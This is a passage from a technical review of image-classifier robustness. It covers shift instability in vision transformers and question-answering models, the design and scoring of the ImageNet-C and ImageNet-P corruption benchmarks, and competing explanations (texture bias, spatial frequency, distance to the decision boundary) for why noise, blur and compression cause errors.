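The choice can change only if the winning crop is near the edge of the picture. For an $n \times n$ picture, $k \times k$ crops and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the probability that the same crop wins after every shift is at least

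$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

assuming the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, this is 91 percent. Smaller crops raise the figure but leave out more of the scene. The method needs no retraining, and it lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 percent.

### Vision transformers

Cutting a picture into 16 × 16 patches subsamples it with a step of 16 pixels. A one-pixel shift moves some pixels into neighbouring patches, so the token computed from each patch can change. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned XCiT, a transformer that also has convolutional layers, to avoid this. They replaced the single large step with several smaller ones and filtered out fine detail before each. They also filtered the output of the nonlinear functions. The attention mechanism did not need replacing, because XCiT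 computes its attention weights from sums over the whole picture, which a circular shift leaves unchanged.

The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet. Consistency is the percentage of labels that stayed the same after a random circular shift.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 69 |
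| APS | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 487 |

APS is perfect for whole-pixel shifts but less reliable for half-pixel shifts, which produce new colour values instead of moving the old ones. Real cameras rarely move a scene by an exact number of pixels, so the alias-free transformer is probably the better protection. It was also more accurate than the other transformers under the worst crop shift of up to six pixels, but it took seven times as long to train as the ordinary version.

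Another approach is to run an existing transformer several times with the patch grid in different positions and average the results. Ercan (2026) did this with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, on tasks such as labelling every pixel in a scene. On one standard dataset, averaging four grid positions raised the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 48.8 to 49.6 percent for DINOv3, and from 43.8 to 45.2 percent for DINOv2. In a test on street scenes, the method took about four times as long as a single run.

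*What DINO saw* (2026) reports that a circular shift barely changed DINOv2's score on a similar task, from 76.2 to 76.0 percent. But the shift could still have changed many individual answers, if it corrected about as many errors as it caused.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in words. They found that circular shifts changed its answer in 6.2 percent of trials, and that at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8 percent of images. The shifts made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. The larger models they tested were more accurate but no more stable.

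In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found similar rates for larger commercial models. They applied eight horizontal circular shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to each image, and at least one shift changed the answer for 19 percent of images with GPT-4o and 17 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now several generations old. The shifts were larger than one pixel, so we can't compare these rates directly with those for classifiers. However, a two-pixel shift changed another model's answer about whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies.

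An answer that changes when the image is slightly altered can be a sign that the model is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 percent of questions correctly overall, but 88 percent of those where its answer stayed the same under all the shifts, rotations and other visual changes that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried. About 71 percent of the questions were stable in this way, which implies an accuracy of only about 56 percent on the rest.

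## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P measure errors on degraded images

Many of the pictures that reach a classifier are degraded because the light was poor, the camera shook or a program compressed the file heavily. At first, researchers tested networks on such pictures using distortions they chose themselves. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published two standard tests. ImageNet-C measures accuracy on corrupted images, and ImageNet-P measures how often the label changes while a picture changes slightly.

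### Early tests of noise, blur and compression

Dodge and Karam tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class. They degraded the images with blur, noise, low contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000, a newer compression format, at about ten strengths each. All four networks lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise. In one example, light blur changed the prediction from Persian cat to toy poodle. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90 levels, accuracy averaged less than 20 percent, although Dodge and Karam thought people could still recognise the pictures easily. Lowering the contrast reduced accuracy less, and JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

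In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested a commercial service that returns several labels for an uploaded picture. They added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255. They increased the share of affected values from 5 percent in steps of 5 percentage points until none of the service's labels related to the original picture. For 100 ImageNet images, this took 14.25 percent noise on average, and 35 percent was enough for all of them. At 10 percent, the top label for a teapot was "Biology". Running a noise filter on the pictures first mostly restored the original labels.

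These results are hard to compare. Hosseini and colleagues measured how much noise could be added to each picture before it was misclassified, while Dodge and Karam measured how many pictures the networks still classified correctly at a given strength of noise. The two studies also used different kinds of noise. A researcher who wanted to show that a new network was robust could choose the distortions and strengths that the network handled best.

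### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the set of distortions in advance to prevent such selective reporting. They chose 15 types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (as when a camera moves rapidly towards an object) |
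| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which gives 75 corruptions. A program applied all of them to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) puts the total at 3.75 million images. Where possible, the program varied the corruption from image to image, such as by giving every foggy image its own pattern of fog. The corrupted images keep their original labels, so ImageNet's labelling faults carry over to ImageNet-C.

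The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. People handle unfamiliar corruptions well, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of a new Instagram filter. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage such training and ask researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly. They also supply four extra corruptions, one per group, for choosing training settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

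The rule still allows networks to train on other distortions that resemble those in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly allow uniform noise, which looks much like the test's Gaussian noise. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that networks did better on a corruption when they had trained on similar distortions. Several training methods that scored well on ImageNet-C did much worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike the benchmark's. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness if the network trained on distortions like those in the test.

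### Corruption Error and mCE

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the error rate of a network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, meaning the percentage of images for which its most probable label is wrong. The Corruption Error (CE) adds up the network's error rates over the five severities and divides the total by AlexNet's:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

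Suppose a network has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent on foggy images, from mildest to most severe, and AlexNet has 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The totals are 250 and 350, so the network's Corruption Error for fog is 250/350, or 71.4 percent. The network makes 28.6 percent fewer errors than AlexNet on these images.

The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabelled 56.5 percent of the images with altered brightness and 92.3 percent of those with impulse noise. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

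A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any kind of image. To measure how much worse it becomes when the images degrade, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error rate on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

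Their printed formula lacks the inner brackets, which might suggest subtracting the clean error only once, but their published results match this version.

Suppose the network in the example has a clean error of 24 percent. AlexNet's is 43.5 percent. Then

$$\frac{250 - 5 \times 24}{350 - 5 \times 43.5} = \frac{130}{132.5} = 98.1\%.$$

The network's error rate in fog is 20 points lower than AlexNet's on average, but it was already 19.5 points lower on clean images. Fog adds 26 points to the network's error rate and 26.5 to AlexNet's, so it affects the two networks almost equally. The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative figures.

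### Results from 2019

The table gives Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later networks related to ResNet that combine information from more layers or parallel paths.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
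| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose slightly to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images, and that robustness "in itself has barely changed".

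This conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. Converting the scores back to ordinary error rates shows that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5 percent on clean images to about 21 percent on corrupted ones, a loss of about 35 points, while ResNet-50's falls from 76.1 to about 39 percent, a loss of about 37. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, ResNet-50 is a considerable improvement, since it keeps 51 percent of its accuracy and AlexNet keeps 37 percent.

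Relative mCE can also make an accurate network look fragile, especially at the highest severities, because it has more accuracy to lose. If a corruption reduced every network to guessing among the 1,000 labels, ResNet-50 would lose 76 percentage points of accuracy and AlexNet 56. ResNet-50's relative Corruption Error would then be 135 percent, even though both networks were equally inaccurate. It is safer to say that ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on all 15 types of corruption, but that the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was about as wide for both networks.

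The newer designs narrowed that gap. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so its lower mCE can't be due to better accuracy on clean images. Size also helped, with the larger DenseNet-161 reaching an mCE of 66.4 and a relative mCE of 84.6.

Error rates also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. ResNet-50 mislabelled about 32 percent of the images with altered brightness but 77 percent of those with impulse noise. Its relative Corruption Error was 62 percent for brightness and 146 percent for elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the picture. This means it lost much less accuracy than AlexNet when brightness changed, but far more under elastic distortion.

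These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the same paper, image preprocessing lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 74.5, and training on restyled pictures lowered it to 69.3. A leaderboard reproduced on ecosyste.ms lists a later training method at 53.6.

### ImageNet-P and flip probability

ImageNet-P tests much smaller changes. Each of its sequences starts with a validation image and changes it gradually over more than 30 frames. The ten kinds of change are two types of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilt and scaling. In a sideways movement sequence, the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time.

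The flip probability is how often the predicted label differs between one frame and the next. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{\#\{(i,t) : \ell_{i,t+1} \ne \ell_{i,t}\}}{m(n-1)},$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the label that the network gives to frame $t$ of sequence $i$. The top line counts the label changes, and the bottom line counts the pairs of adjacent frames. If the label changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability for that sequence is 3/30, or 10 percent. Noise sequences work differently because each frame contains fresh noise and does not build on the one before. The formula then compares every noisy frame with the clean image.

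ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6 percent between adjacent frames under scaling, or almost five label changes in 30 steps, although each step changes the picture's size only slightly. This is an average over many photographs, so some may have kept one label throughout while others changed repeatedly.

AlexNet did worse than ResNet-18 under scaling, with a flip probability of 23.5 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's flip probability by AlexNet's to get a flip rate, which is 66 percent for ResNet-18 in this case. They then average the flip rates over the ten kinds of change. ResNet-50 scored 58.0 percent on this average. Its flip probability under one-pixel movement was about 4.8 percent, close to the 5.5 percent that Shifman and Weiss later found for random one-pixel shifts.

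Networks that do well on ImageNet-C do not always have the most stable predictions on ImageNet-P. VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). Batch normalization lowered VGG-19's mCE by more than seven points and its flip rate by less than two.

Flip probability, like perturbation robustness, does not depend on the correct label, so it should be reported alongside accuracy. A second measure, top-5 distance, tracks how much the five most probable labels change order or drop off the list, which matters for services that show users several suggestions.

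### JPEG compression on top of every corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. A picture with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight compression damage, and the pictures in the JPEG category have been compressed twice.

People can hardly see the extra damage from compression, but it can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a test of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, after training on images with Gaussian noise. The network was 57 percent accurate when the researchers added the most severe Gaussian noise to the validation images in memory, but only 10 percent accurate on the released files, which had the same corruption and were also compressed. In one example, it labelled the uncompressed picture "space shuttle" with 99 percent confidence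 and the compressed one "submarine".

Compression can also change which training method appears to work. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, training with noise raised InceptionV3's accuracy from 40.3 to 67.5 percent when the researchers applied the noise in memory, but only from 36.6 to 40.3 percent on the released files. With the mildest fog, the noise-trained network was two points less accurate than the ordinary one when the researchers applied the fog in memory, but over one point more accurate on the released files.

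According to the project notes on ecosyste.ms, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the released files because everyone then tests on identical pictures. These files are JPEG-compressed, as many real photographs are, so the combination of noise and compression is not unrealistic. But the "Gaussian noise" score then measures the effect of both, and researchers can't compare it with a score from images they corrupted themselves. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore keeps the two versions separate.

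### Equal weights and the AlexNet baseline

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness takes into account how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the mCE gives all 15 types the same weight. Snow therefore counts as much as brightness, which may suit a camera in the Arctic better than one in a warehouse.

Some of the 15 corruption types also overlap more than others. Laugros and colleagues measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. Suppose training on blur improves results on noisy images 60 percent as much as training on noise does, and training on noise improves results on blurred images 40 percent as much as training on blur does. The overlap between blur and noise is the average, 0.5. They calculated this for every pair of corruptions with two types of network, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noises overlapped strongly with one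 another, and the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably.

The three noises, the four blurs and pixelation contributed most to the overlap, and these eight make up more than half of the mCE. A training method that helps with them can therefore lower the mCE greatly while helping less with the other seven. Laugros and colleagues checked this with four ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained to resist corruptions. They also tested two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers the edges of the picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square in a random place. The table gives average Corruption Errors.

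| Training | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with the first group than with the second. The difference was largest for ANT, which gained 21 points on the first and five on the second. Three of the four did worse than ordinary training when part of the picture was missing. A lower mCE therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will make fewer errors on a corruption outside the benchmark.

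Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another weighting. Because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness than on impulse noise, one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. The effect on the total is usually small. For example, lowering the brightness error by ten points and raising the impulse noise error by ten would improve the mCE by only about half a point.

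The greater problem is that people may mistake the mCE for the percentage of images mislabelled. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but mislabelled about 61 percent of the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline would work, including an imaginary network that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average error rate. This average would be easier to understand, but it would give hard corruptions more influence than they have now.

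### Synthetic effects and the 3D version

A program produced every corruption in ImageNet-C, mostly regardless of what the picture shows. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) object in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* that many of these pictures could not come from a real camera. ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally when it imitates camera motion, but in a photograph taken from a moving car, a nearby fence blurs much more than a distant hill.

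They designed 20 corruptions, most of which take distance into account. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clean colour at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre, an object five metres away keeps 61 percent of its colour, and one 30 metres away keeps 5 percent. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, so it can hide a near object as much as a far one.

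Ordinary photographs don't record distance, so Kar and colleagues estimated it with another neural network. They used these estimates to make ImageNet-3DCC, a version of ImageNet's validation images with some of the new corruptions. The results generally resembled those on ImageNet-C, which is some reassurance that the simpler effects are useful. But the training methods ANT and AugMix performed similarly on ImageNet-3DCC, although ANT had a better mCE on ImageNet-C.

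The 3D corruptions are still synthetic. To check their realism, Kar and colleagues compared 200 refocused images with versions made in the visual effects program Adobe After Effects. A network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, but the network was estimating the direction of surfaces, not classifying objects, and neither set came from a real out-of-focus camera. ImageNet-3DCC also keeps the AlexNet baseline, so its scores are as easy to misread as ImageNet-C's.

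### Severities that may destroy the object

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". An error on a picture that nobody can recognize is hardly a flaw in the network. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal values, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

Unrecognisable pictures also make networks' scores more alike. In the invented fog example, the network's error rate at severity 5 was 70 percent and AlexNet's was 90 percent. If the fog were so thick that both reached 99 percent, the Corruption Error would rise from 71.4 to 77.7 percent, although neither network had changed. Readers can't detect this problem from a single mCE, but reporting each severity separately would avoid it.

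Another weakness of the five settings is that the same setting can affect two pictures very differently. Brightening may reveal the object in a dark photograph but wash it out in a pale one. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the visible damage to each picture, from 0 for none to 1 for the loss of all visual information. They divided this range into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. ImageNet-C had low coverage despite its 250,000 pictures per type of corruption. Shen and colleagues instead drew settings at random from the whole range and averaged accuracy over all levels of damage.

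Researchers also showed corrupted pictures to 7,718 people for a fifth of a second each. No network matched people's accuracy and consistency across the whole range of damage, although a few did slightly better at particular levels. Many heavily corrupted pictures must therefore still be recognisable. However, people chose from 16 broad categories, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are specific dog breeds. Someone who can see that a blurred picture shows a dog may be unable to name its breed, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the severity 5 pictures are a fair test with all 1,000 labels.

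### CIFAR-10-C

Testing a network on 3.75 million photographs takes a lot of computation, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions. The most convenient is CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same types of corruption to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each file in the data record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), starts with all 10,000 images at severity 1 and ends with them at severity 5. The files store exact colour values, which avoids the confusion that JPEG compression causes in ImageNet-C.

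*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that an ordinary network with 95 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 76.3 percent on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was 51 percent on images with glass blur and 53 percent on those with impulse noise, but 94 percent when only the brightness changed.

In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Contrast may be one example. Altering it lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about three points, to 92 percent, while an ordinary InceptionV3 fell from 76 to 45 percent on the ImageNet version.

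## Why noise, blur and compression change the answer

People can often name the object in a corrupted photograph that a network misclassifies, so lost information cannot explain all the errors. Researchers have proposed several other overlapping explanations, each of which fits some corruptions better than others.

### Learning one distortion at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs. Both sorted pictures into 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", and people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The researchers altered the pictures in 12 ways. People and networks did about equally well after changes of colour, but people did better after all the other changes, including noise, blur and rotation. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152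 labelled almost every picture "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks, each on one type of distortion. Each network did far better than people on the distortion it was trained on, so a standard network can learn to handle even strong noise. But this ability often did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

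Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight distortions, but not on either salt-and-pepper noise or noise that slightly changes every pixel, were 11 to 14 percent accurate on the missing kind. Guessing gives about 6 percent, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70 percent. This may be because the two kinds of noise call for different remedies. A network can reduce the effect of salt-and-pepper noise by giving little weight to pure black and white pixels, but this does not help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

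In other experiments, training on one corruption gave much better protection against others. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. An ordinary network kept 79 percent of its accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, while one trained with Gaussian noise kept 98 percent. Training with one kind of blur also helped with other kinds, but not with noise.

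Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on every corruption in a set except one. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the omitted corruption from 54 to 90 percent for impulse noise, but only from 90 to 91 percent for fog.

The strength of the noise may explain much of the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues used noise strong enough to reduce an ordinary network almost to guessing, and they added the uniform noise to grey pictures with only 30 percent of their contrast. Laugros and colleagues used weaker noise and fewer categories. Networks evidently don't have to learn every kind of noise separately, but training on one kind doesn't guarantee that they can handle another kind when it is strong.

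### Texture and shape

A network might identify many animals from the fine texture of a patch of fur or skin, without using their outlines. Noise, blur and compression alter texture more than outlines, so a network that depends on texture should make more errors on corrupted pictures than a person does.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, looked for this dependence with pictures that combined the shape of one object and the texture of another. In one example, a cat had the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant". They showed 1,280 such pictures to people and networks, and counted the answers that matched the shape ($n_s$) or the texture ($n_t$):

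$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

A network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each image. A version of ResNet-50 with a receptive field of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct label among its top five for 70 percent of the validation images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture less useful. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. Training on the repainted and original pictures together reduced errors on 13 of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C.

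Blur was an exception. The network trained only on repainted pictures was more sensitive to it than the ordinary network, perhaps because the paintings contain so much sharp detail. Repainting also makes the training pictures more varied, which might make a network more robust whether or not it uses shape.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the explanation more widely by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Shape bias did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images, and networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. They also note that an earlier training method increased shape bias without making networks more robust to corruptions. Shape bias may still help in some cases, but it does not explain robustness to corruptions in general.

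The shape-bias score also hides how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. In the paper's tests, convolutional networks choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels recognised the shape in an average of 4 percent of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21 percent. A low shape bias on these pictures therefore describes a preference among the minority of answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

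Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one kind of information at a time instead of making shape and texture conflict. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture. It kept 28 percent when they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes such as an eye or a wheel. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 percent.

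Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on small shapes. But their comparison may understate the importance of texture, because their smoothing left about half of the fine detail in place and shuffling the pieces creates false edges between them.

### Low and high spatial frequencies

We can also divide the information in a picture by scale. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each alternating between light and dark at its own rate, called its spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top. High frequencies describe fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the highest frequency has 112 cycles across the picture, so it alternates at every pixel.

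Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise adds energy evenly across all frequencies, so it affects the weak high frequencies most. Blur and JPEG compression remove high-frequency energy, as *FSANet* (2026) confirms. Lower contrast has a different effect. If $m$ is the average shade of a picture $x$ and $c$ is the fraction of the contrast that remains, the change is

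$$x' - x = -(1-c)(x - m).$$

This is a faded negative of the picture itself, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies too. The same is true of fog.

Yin and colleagues used these differences to explain why training with noise helps against some corruptions and hurts against others. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C for three networks. The last one was trained and run with a low-pass filter, which removes the high frequencies from each picture first.

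| Images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy images and helped with JPEG compression, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on foggy images and 25 points on images with altered contrast. According to Yin and colleagues, the noise makes fine detail unreliable during training, so the network learns to depend more on low frequencies and then makes more errors when a corruption alters them. The filtered network had the same strengths and weaknesses on most corruptions, which supports this explanation. Its gains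 on blur are weaker evidence because the filter had blurred its training images.

In a more direct test, the researchers added noise at one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. On ImageNet, a filter that removes the lowest frequencies raised accuracy in fog from 57 to 65 percent but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45 to 40 percent.

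The frequency explanation is much less useful for finding a remedy for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average energy as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent in the mildest fog and from 74 to 46 percent in the heaviest.

A network may learn to do without high frequencies more easily than low ones, which contain most of the picture. The energy at each frequency is also an incomplete description of a corruption, because it leaves out how the waves of different frequencies line up. Fog and random noise can have the same energy at every frequency and still look quite different.

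Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks and found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on images containing only low frequencies and average accuracy on corrupted and other difficult images. Networks that could make some use of high frequencies tended to do better on the difficult images. They also measured the range of frequencies in which noise most disrupts recognition. The centre of this range did not correlate with any of their performance measures.

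These results are strong evidence against the rule that using less fine detail makes a network more robust. They do not contradict Yin and colleagues' results for individual corruptions, because gains on noise and losses on fog can cancel out when averaged.

### Random noise and nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors caused by noise and by small attacks are closely related, because both depend on how near the decision boundary is to the original image.

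Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat. Gaussian noise moves the photograph in a random direction, but only the part of the movement that points straight at the boundary matters. That part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the noise in a single colour value, however many values the picture has. If the boundary is a distance $d$ away, the error rate $\mu$ is the probability that this part is larger than $d$:

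$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

Take noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 25 levels out of 255, and an error rate of 1 percent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the boundary is $0.1 \times 2.33$, or about 0.23, away. A 224 × 224 photograph has $n = 150{,}528$ colour values, so the noise has a typical length of

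$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39.$$

The network classifies about 99 percent of the noisy copies correctly, even though they lie about 39 away from the original. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary finds an error at a distance of 0.23, less than a hundredth as far. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same noise would have a length of about 5.5, and the boundary would still be 0.23 away. Larger images therefore widen the gap in size between random noise and a well-chosen change, even if the boundary stays at the same distance.

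To check the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues measured how much noise caused errors in 1 percent of an image's noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. For example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ changed the label of a panda photograph to "miniature poodle" in 0.1 percent of copies. The formula predicts that this boundary is 0.246 away, and an attack found an error at 0.189. Another attack, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for one label does not show how close the nearest error is.

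The flat-boundary model ignores curved boundaries and narrow regions of error. A classifier that was wrong only about pictures more than about 39 away from the original, in any direction, could have the same 1 percent error rate in noise even though it made no errors close to the original. Conversely, a thin spike of wrong answers could reach almost to the photograph while random noise hardly ever landed in it. Ford and colleagues found one clear exception to the flat model, an MNIST network that training against attacks had made more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise.

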